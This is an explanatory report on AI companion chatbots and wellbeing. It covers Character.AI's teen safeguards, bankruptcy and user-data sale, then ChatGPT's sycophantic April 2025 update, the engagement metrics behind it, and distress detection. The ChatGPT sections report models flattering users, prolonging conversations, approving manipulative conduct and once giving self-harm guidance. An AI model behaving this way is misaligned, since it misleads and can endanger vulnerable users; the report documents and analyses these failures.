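The parental reports listed a teenager's average daily time on the platform and the characters they talked to most, but left out the conversations, so a parent would not learn from them that a child had mentioned suicide. Because teenagers had to set up the reports themselves, the parents of a child who was hiding heavy use were the least likely to get one. The company does not appear to have reported how many families signed up, or whether teenagers used the app less afterwards.

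The ban on open-ended chat went much further. In August 2025, 44 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to AI companies about child safety. In the letter, published by their national association (NAAG, 2025), they asked the companies to see children "through the eyes of a parent, not the eyes of a predator". When Character.AI announced the ban that October, it said that regulators and news reports had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when content filters work perfectly.

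Giella quotes Character.AI calling the changes "extraordinary steps" and in many respects more conservative than those of its peers. That seems fair, since the company gave up conversations with about a tenth of its registered users. It also phased the change in, starting with a limit of two hours a day. This was gentler than Replika's sudden removal of erotic role-play.

The ban's effect depends on how well the company can identify minors. It announced new age checks at the same time, but does not appear to have published how many under-18s they miss or how many adults they wrongly exclude. There is also no public data on what happened to the teenagers who lost their characters, such as whether they went back to their friends or moved to an app with fewer safeguards.

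Giella reports that in 2026 Character.AI announced further measures, including more support for users who express thoughts of suicide and stronger monitoring of conversations. By then the company had been adding safeguards for more than a year but had not published evidence that any of them had improved a user's condition.

### A year-long study of adult users

The best evidence on long-term use of Character.AI comes from adults. *Living with AI Companions*, published by Yutong Zhang and colleagues in September 2026, surveyed 1,182 American users, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. Participants had used the platform for more than a month and talked to at least three characters.

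The researchers measured engagement in three ways. For interaction intensity, they combined answers to seven questions, including how long people chatted each day, whether the characters had become part of their routine and whether they would be sorry to lose them. For companionship use, they looked at whether people treated the characters as company, and for self-disclosure, at how readily people shared personal matters. Well-being was the average of six answers on a seven-point scale, covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from others.

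The table uses standardised coefficients to show how each kind of engagement at follow-up was related to well-being and to time spent with others in person. The −0.08, for example, means that when intensity was one standard deviation higher, well-being was 0.08 standard deviations lower. The analysis of well-being adjusted for people's well-being and engagement a year earlier.

| Engagement at follow-up | Well-being | Time with people in person | Path to well-being through time in person |
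|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.02 |
| Companionship use | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.02 |

These associations are small; −0.08 is probably about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The association between self-disclosure and well-being fell just short of statistical significance.

The link between intensity at the start and intensity a year later had a coefficient of 0.42. Multiplying this by −0.08 gives about −0.03, the study's estimate of the link between early intensity and lower well-being through continued use. Early intensity had no significant direct link to later well-being.

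Zhang and colleagues suggest that companions may take up time that people would otherwise spend with others. More intensive users spent less time with people in person (−0.17), and those who spent more time with people had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying these gives the −0.02 in the last column. The paper's abstract attributes the lower well-being "mainly" to reduced contact, but its figures don't support this. After the researchers accounted for time in person, the coefficient for intensity was still −0.06, so reduced contact explains less than a third of the association. The remaining association was no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero.

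The study can't show whether engagement, time with people or well-being changed first, because the researchers measured all three in the same follow-up survey. Someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and talk to characters more, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers simulated engagement at earlier points in the year, and the association became weaker as they relied more on the first survey. Participants reported their own use, social contact and well-being, and may have misjudged them.

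Dropout is another problem. 63% of the original participants did not return, many because they had left the recruitment website. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to come back. The researchers' statistical correction can adjust only for differences they measured. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 to 4.41 between the surveys, but the first average covers all 1,182 participants and the second only the 439 who returned, so the drop does not mean that the typical user became less satisfied.

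Of those who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots, and the main analysis counted their engagement as zero. Without them, the association between intensity and well-being was somewhat stronger, at −0.12. Among the other 331, the number who described their characters partly as companions rose from 173 to 217. Some people therefore seem to start using the chatbots for other reasons and later come to see them as companions. A company that asked users about their purpose only at sign-up would miss this change.

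The study's findings are a reason to track users' social lives as well as their time on the app. Everyone in the study was at least 18, so it did not measure whether the safeguards for teenagers worked.

### Why the company ran out of money

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a court-supervised process for companies that can't pay their debts, on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. It planned to sell the business and would close the platform if no suitable buyer appeared. Subscriptions would continue for now, and users could still download their data or delete their accounts.

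The chief executive gave a more detailed explanation in a declaration to the court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays 404 Media's account of the declaration, the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024. Its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. By 2026 it had cut computing costs to about $7 million a month, partly by adapting open models instead of developing its own, but it was still losing $8–9 million a month in August.

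Safeguards and lawsuits therefore can't be the main reason for the company's failure. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without its legal costs. High engagement may have made its finances worse, because every reply cost money and most users evidently paid little or nothing. The company introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, which gave it new ways to earn money from long conversations around the time it was ending them for teenagers.

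### The sale of users' conversations

Character.AI's accounts and stored conversations were among the most valuable assets it could sell in bankruptcy to repay its creditors. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address the company's safety and privacy problems. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) describes the coalition as bipartisan. According to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026), the company's draft sale contract still left out all nine conditions the coalition wanted.

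On 23 November, 42 attorneys general formally objected to the sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the data for sale included conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, some of them with characters posing as therapists or physicians. Each chat came with the user's profile and internet address, and with a risk score if the company had flagged the user.

Risk scores may help a company support users in distress, but they also give it a list of its most vulnerable customers. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could have passed the data on and would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. In that policy, the company had told users that it did not sell personal information for money.

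The ban on open-ended chat stopped new conversations with under-18s, but a year later the attorneys general were still objecting to the sale of chats from children's accounts.

They also objected to the first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose its offer as the starting bid. Harrison Dupré reports that the offer was $10 million and that the judge accepted it as the starting bid only on the condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

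Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December. Character.ai values the winning bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Cash makes up $24.7 million of that, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

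Character.AI denies that the deal is a data sale and says user information is moving with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories. This benefits attached users, who might otherwise suddenly lose a companion. The company has also promised not to transfer under-18s' accounts or data, which meets one of the states' main demands. The promise will not protect teenagers whom the company has mistaken for adults, and the announcement gives no plan for deleting the data left behind. But deleting it could destroy evidence that families need for future lawsuits.

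### What a new owner would owe users

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company, but states can usually keep enforcing their laws. Character.AI also asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the new owner would generally not be responsible for harm that happened before the sale. A family with an unsettled claim would have to seek payment from what remains of the old company, alongside its other creditors. The two winning bids bring in about $45 million in cash, roughly what the company was losing every five months.

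The new owner would still have to obey consumer-protection law and the newer state laws on companion chatbots. But it could reverse voluntary safeguards wherever the law allows, including Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for teenagers everywhere. Smirks and Pangs has said it is committed to maintaining the platform's safety and privacy standards, but safeguards also need staff to run and improve them. The only employee it had to hire under the contract that the attorneys general criticised was Character.AI's top lawyer.

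The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026. The attorneys general want any approval to include binding protections for users and to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. If the court approves the sale, the company expects to hand over the platform around 31 December.

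## ChatGPT in April 2025: an update chosen on user preference and return rate

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update, which had made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the company's explanation. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Together they show how OpenAI, despite having many safety tests, released a model that its own staff had doubts about.

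### How OpenAI chose the update

OpenAI began tracking ChatGPT use closely in early 2023, when it hired an audience-measurement company to measure hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the Times that the tracking was controversial at first, because researchers had judged their work by whether it impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

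For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on a small share of users. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily than to the others.

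HH also had to pass what the company calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a weaker warning, saying that some testers felt the model was slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but left it out of the formal test results. In both accounts, managers weighed the testers' doubts against the positive user data and released HH. OpenAI now calls this "the wrong call".

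OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. Users complained almost at once. One user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

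That version, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too flattering. In March, he and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the model's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst version but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder one. During those months, some users had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT.

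### What the thumbs-up reward did

OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning, using reward signals that score each reply on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects what the model learns.

The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The update also improved ChatGPT's use of memory, meaning what it retains about a user, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

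An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and under the old rewards an honest reply scores 0.20 more than a flattering one. The thumbs-up reward reduces this lead by 0.15, and a second change reduces it by another 0.15. If engineers test either change alone, the honest reply still scores 0.05 more. With both changes, the flattering reply scores 0.10 more, so training pushes the model towards flattery, even if nobody intended this and the reward for honesty is still in place.

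GPT-4o had learned from users' preferences before April. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI trained the model heavily on which of two replies people chose, a comparison ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. Early versions trained this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. If the report is right, this training made the model more appealing but not much more capable.

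### Why the tests missed the flattery

OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs without real users, covered maths, coding, chat quality and personality, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users who wanted help doing harm, with some questions about suicide and health. A model that praised a bad business plan could pass all of these tests. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and chatbots that mirror a user's feelings, but it had not yet made this work part of its release process. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

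A different problem with the A/B test was that it measured what the update had been trained to increase. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them, even if its advice is no better. Running the same test with more users or for longer would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50% more often than humans did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, participants rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. An A/B test of preference and return would therefore also have favoured the sycophantic model, even though its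 replies made participants less inclined to act considerately towards others.

Averages can also hide rare harm. If an update harmed one user in a thousand, a test with 10,000 users would include about ten harmed users. If those ten became dependent on the chatbot and started coming back every day, they would slightly improve its return rate.

### "Healthy engagement"

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also said it would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

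The first of these changes is the most useful because it allows a small team's judgement to outweigh favourable user data. But staff must still be willing to use that power when a popular model is ready to launch. OpenAI does not appear to have named any launch it has since stopped for sycophancy, so outsiders can't tell how well the rule works.

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success and argues that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". The company says it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. It also says that people ChatGPT helps will want to keep subscribing. It had changed how it used feedback, without explaining how, and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, made the same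 case to the Times, and the company calls its aim "healthy engagement".

This argument is reasonable for a chatbot used as a tool. People who get a correct answer about a tax form will probably come back with the next one, while people who get a wrong answer may not. Choosing updates by return rate also conflicts less with safeguards than Chai's training on conversation length did, because a break reminder that ends a conversation doesn't lower the return rate if the user comes back the next day.

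Return rate is weaker evidence of usefulness for emotional support, because a user may leave after recovering or return every day while getting worse. The period over which return is measured also matters. Someone with occasional questions can be satisfied using a chatbot once a month, so a company that tries to turn monthly users into daily ones wants more than evidence that its product is useful.

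GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, validated users less, and some complained that it felt cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, according to four employees. He wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo of goals, one of which was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

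OpenAI could meet that goal without flattering anyone, for example by making ChatGPT faster or attracting new users. But Turley had linked the problem to the model's manner, which gave staff a reason to make it warmer. Altman had said in mid-October that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and OpenAI began letting users choose a "friendly" personality.

According to a report by The Information, cited by the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI had begun to prioritize engagement metrics when tuning finished models, with the aim of getting people to log in daily. Some employees objected. The Decoder attributes ChatGPT's tendency to end replies with several suggestions for what to ask next to this change, although such suggestions can also be useful.

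In December Altman raised the alert to "code red". His memo asked for more personalisation, faster and more reliable replies, and answers to a wider range of questions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* (2025).

### What OpenAI measured in 2026

On a podcast in March 2026, Turley was asked to divide 100 points among all possible metrics and gave all 100 to long-term retention, according to a summary, Stellar Moments' *ChatGPT's Next Act* (2026). He said that what counts is "whether or not people are coming back in three months". He added that many users who leave return months later, because it takes time to discover what ChatGPT can do for them.

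Three-month retention is a better measure than a short A/B test, because the novelty of a flattering chatbot may have worn off by then. But it can't distinguish users who find ChatGPT useful from those who feel unable to do without it. According to the same summary, the product team discusses how to measure self-actualisation, meaning whether people are fulfilling their potential. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a measure.

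OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, six months after signing up, adult users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The figures come from a 0.1% sample of accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026. OpenAI presents this growth as a picture of "how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity". The greater variety of tasks suggests that people were finding new uses, but the number of messages is poor evidence of benefit.

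OpenAI's commercial position partly explains its interest in retention. ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and keeping subscribers remained a challenge, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Growth then recovered, and ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, up 200 million in two months. More than 100 million ChatGPT users now pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg.

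OpenAI also decided to retire GPT-4o, a model that some of its most attached users loved, on 13 February 2026. At the time, 0.1% of users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) puts that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. That estimate looks low for a product with more than 800 million weekly users, so the true number may have been several times higher. Users who objected found the newer GPT-5.2 less in tune with them, partly because its safeguards discouraged close relationships with the chatbot. If OpenAI had cared only about keeping these users, it would have had a reason to leave GPT-4o available, although maintaining old models also costs money.

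### The four-week study by OpenAI and MIT

OpenAI had evidence about heavy use a month before it released HH. It had run a four-week trial with researchers from the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 adults agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Fang, Liu and colleagues reported the trial in March 2025 in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The chatbot used text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. Participants talked about anything they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a set impersonal topic such as how historical events shaped technology.

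The table shows how each of the four outcomes was related to the time people spent with the chatbot. A positive coefficient means that people who used it longer each day had higher scores after four weeks, adjusted for their earlier scores.

| Outcome | Scale | Average at the first measurement | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | 2.22 | 0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0–5 | 3.23 | −0.05 |
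| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | 1.45 | 0.10 |
| Problematic use, such as compulsive use | 1–5 | 1.20 | 0.04 |

Heavier users did worse on all four measures, and the results were too consistent to be plausibly due to chance. But while the researchers assigned the version and the topic, participants decided whether to stop after five minutes or continue for twenty. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and also become lonelier, even if the chatbot had no effect or helped a little. Adjusting for loneliness at the start can't remove this problem, because the relationship ended later.

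Most people also stayed close to the minimum. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The trial therefore contains little information about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. Researchers could test whether longer use causes harm by randomly assigning participants to talk for either five or thirty minutes a day.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain both changes.

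The comparison between versions gives some support to engaging design. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. Among people who spent equal time, both voices were associated with less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text. These advantages shrank or disappeared among heavier users, especially with the neutral voice.

Even this result is only partly randomised, because the assigned version affected how long people talked. Six minutes a day was average for people using the engaging voice but unusually long for people using text, so comparing the groups at equal time compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users. Comparing everyone assigned to each version, without adjusting for time, would have kept the benefit of random assignment.

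OpenAI and MIT also examined ordinary use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated tools to analyse more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. The psychology news site PsyPost describes one that followed 2,149 people in four English-speaking countries for a year, asking them up to four times about their loneliness and their social use of chatbots. It found that turning to a chatbot when lonely may make loneliness worse. Repeated questioning is more informative than a single survey, but something else in people's lives could still have caused both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

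### Liking a chatbot and wanting it

The 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closer to answering the question that OpenAI's A/B test left open, because it randomly assigned a feature that makes a chatbot appealing. The researchers, mostly from Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute, used a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure something gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person who has become dependent may keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

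A language model converts text into long lists of numbers as it generates a reply. The researchers trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes the model's replies friendlier, more personal and more relationship-seeking when added to those lists. They could add the full vector (a dose of +1), subtract it (−1) or use a dose in between. This controlled the model's behaviour more precisely than written instructions, which participants might have overridden by asking the chatbot to behave differently. In a preliminary test with 297 people, larger doses made the model seem steadily more relationship-seeking without making its replies less coherent.

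The trial lasted four weeks, and 89% of participants completed it. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British politics, and gave some of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

People preferred moderate warmth. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a dose of about +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28, so developers were moving towards the level that had the most effect.

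Warm versions lost much of their early advantage over the month, partly because participants tired of them and partly because others came to like the cold versions more. People never found the warm versions more helpful, but they felt better understood by them, by about 10 points out of 100. This feeling also faded. Participants felt sadder each week when their conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with warm versions.

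At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice as high as among people who had talked to it only once. This makes the claim of attachment more convincing than questionnaires alone would, although people assigned to the coldest version also said goodbye fairly often.

For each participant, the researchers then checked whether liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Both rose in 45% of participants. In 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a sign of dependency forming. About a quarter of participants would have shown this pattern if their answers had fluctuated at random, so the 23% figure doesn't show how many became dependent. The difference between the randomly assigned versions is better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one,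 and one more for every 11 given warm, emotional conversations instead of cold, political ones.

The emotional conversations most closely resemble confiding in ChatGPT. Participants liked them more at first and came to rely on the chatbot more. After a month, however, their emotional health was slightly worse (by 0.06 standard deviations) than that of people who had discussed politics. A comparison with people in a separate study who had only one conversation suggests that talking about politics did some good, while talking about feelings had no effect either way. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

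These results help explain why HH looked so good. A thumbs-up mainly records whether a user liked a response at that moment, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that such short-term preferences overestimate how much people will approve of a warm model later. Return rate is closer to a measure of how much people want to use the model. In the trial, warm versions increased people's intention to seek AI companionship but had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health, so a higher return rate would be weak evidence of either benefit or harm.

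The trial is a limited guide to ChatGPT. Participants had agreed to talk every weekday, so the trial measured what they said they wanted, not whether they came back by choice. It also used a much smaller model than the leading commercial ones, and a vulnerable person who talks for hours might react very differently.

No trial published by December 2026 appears to have repeated this design on a commercial chatbot. *Tailored to you* (2026) examines one part of it by studying over time how personalising a model affects people who ask it for personal advice. This effect matters because, in earlier research the paper cites, people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. An Oxford Internet Institute project running until the end of 2026 uses a randomised trial to test whether prolonged use of language models changes how people see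 and treat one another.

OpenAI could answer much of the question itself. A trial needs about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations. The company could ask that many users in each group of an A/B test to complete the five-question wellbeing scale that Kirk and colleagues used, once before the test and again a month later. It would need to invite more users because some would not answer the second time, and it would have to wait a month before choosing which version to release.

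## ChatGPT since 2025: detecting users in distress

Until 2025, OpenAI did not search ChatGPT conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation material, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. When the company released the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering, it therefore had no good way to tell how many vulnerable users were getting worse. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized, and three died.

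Some OpenAI staff had seen the risk much earlier. In 2020, when Replika ran on one of the company's language models, the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

Since early 2023 OpenAI has trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to steer users towards help, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Its systems also labelled individual messages. Fortune (2025) reports that they identified 377 messages as self-harm content in the conversations of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. The software could evidently recognise many such messages, but OpenAI seems to have had no effective way to respond as they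 accumulated.

### The safeguards added since August 2025

OpenAI started in August 2025 with reminders to take a break during long sessions. In September it added parental controls, which let a parent link an account to a teenager's and receive an alert if the teenager shows signs of acute distress.

OpenAI also began to change which model answers a distressed user. When a conversation showed signs of acute distress, software called a router switched it to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. In OpenAI's tests, these models followed safety guidelines more consistently. They are also slower, and by October OpenAI planned to use the quicker GPT-5 Instant in such conversations if the user had not chosen a reasoning model.

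That month OpenAI updated GPT-5 itself. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). With their advice, the company wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing sensitive conversations and desirable replies. It uses these guides to train the model and to measure its behavior.

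The latest major additions appear to date from May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate another adult as a trusted contact, who must accept within a week. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message that says self-harm came up and asks them to check in on the user, but includes nothing else from the chat.

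The other addition deals with signs of risk that are spread over several conversations. Someone might mention suicide in one chat and ask a question in another that would seem harmless on its own. A separate model now writes brief notes about serious risks, which OpenAI calls safety summaries, and ChatGPT can use them in later chats for a limited time (OpenAI, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

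OpenAI also told the Times that it would start verifying ages in December 2025 and give teenagers a more restrictive model. As at Character.AI, how well this works depends on how many children the system mistakes for adults. Eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 still accused it of not taking appropriate steps to find out whether users were children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

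Parental alerts and trusted contacts help only people who have set them up before a crisis, and the loneliest users may have nobody to nominate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports "encouraging engagement from families" with parental controls, but the company does not appear to have published how many people use either feature, how many alerts it has sent, or what happened afterwards.

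### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI published its first estimates in October 2025. The table converts them into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
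| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general. The number of users who have suicidal thoughts each week is therefore probably well above 1.2 million.

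A company can make this kind of estimate by running a detector over a sample of conversations and correcting the count for the detector's errors. When a problem is rare, the result depends heavily on how accurately the company knows the rate of false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the people at risk, wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, and flags 1.13% of users in total. The true share at risk is then about 0.15%. With the same total, the share would be 0.26% if the detector wrongly flagged 0.9% of the others, and only 0.03% if it wrongly flagged 1.1%. Misjudging the false-alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point raises or lowers the estimate by about three-quarters.

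OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results, and that its figures may change as its definitions and methods do. OpenAI's post does not give the detector's error rates, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error.

The detector also relies only on text, so it can miss a person who hides suicidal thoughts and flag a novelist who writes about them. The figures don't measure how much ChatGPT contributed to users' distress, because many of these users may have been just as distressed before they used it. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the danger, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. But that range estimates how many people might be vulnerable to a flattering chatbot, and most of them will never have a crisis.

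### Why most alarms can be false

OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning shows how hard it is to identify users at risk. By that estimate, 1.2 million of 800 million people are at risk and 798.8 million are not. The table gives weekly results for two hypothetical detectors that both catch 90% of those at risk but wrongly flag different numbers of the others.

| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
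|---|---|---|
| At-risk users found | 1.08 million | 1.08 million |
| At-risk users missed | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| False alarms | 8 million | 800,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 57% |

The first detector correctly identifies 99% of the people who are not at risk, but seven out of eight of its flags are wrong. People who are not at risk far outnumber those who are, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces seven false flags for every correct one.

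A real detector shows the same effect. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations from Ash without seeing the detector's results, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The detector, a language model, had flagged all six and five of the other 594, so 55% of its flags were right and its false-alarm rate was about 0.8%. If it performed equally well among ChatGPT's users, with 0.15% at risk instead of 1%, only about 15% of its flags would be right. This estimate is rough, because six cases are very few and Ash's figures count conversations, while OpenAI's count people.

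### Reviewers, privacy and thresholds

In the Therabot trial, staff could monitor every conversation. At ChatGPT's scale, reading just the flagged conversations would take about 13,000 reviewers with the first hypothetical detector and about 2,700 with the second, assuming each flag takes three minutes and each reviewer reads for 35 hours a week. OpenAI's "small team" can handle trusted-contact cases only because the feature is optional and the software passes on the cases that look serious.

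A detector usually gives each conversation a score and acts when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more people at risk but causes more false alarms. In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that it had failed to block some content because its software underestimated how serious the content was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

The right threshold for flagging a user as distressed depends on what the flag triggers. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so a low threshold makes sense. A mistaken message to a parent could expose a private matter or start a family conflict, which justifies a higher threshold and a human check. OpenAI reviews cases before it alerts a trusted contact. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, but might refer cases in which someone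 threatened others.

Human review also reduces users' privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The complaint is unproven and not specifically about safety reviews. But people who expect a stranger to read their words may stop mentioning suicide, and the detector would then miss more people at risk.

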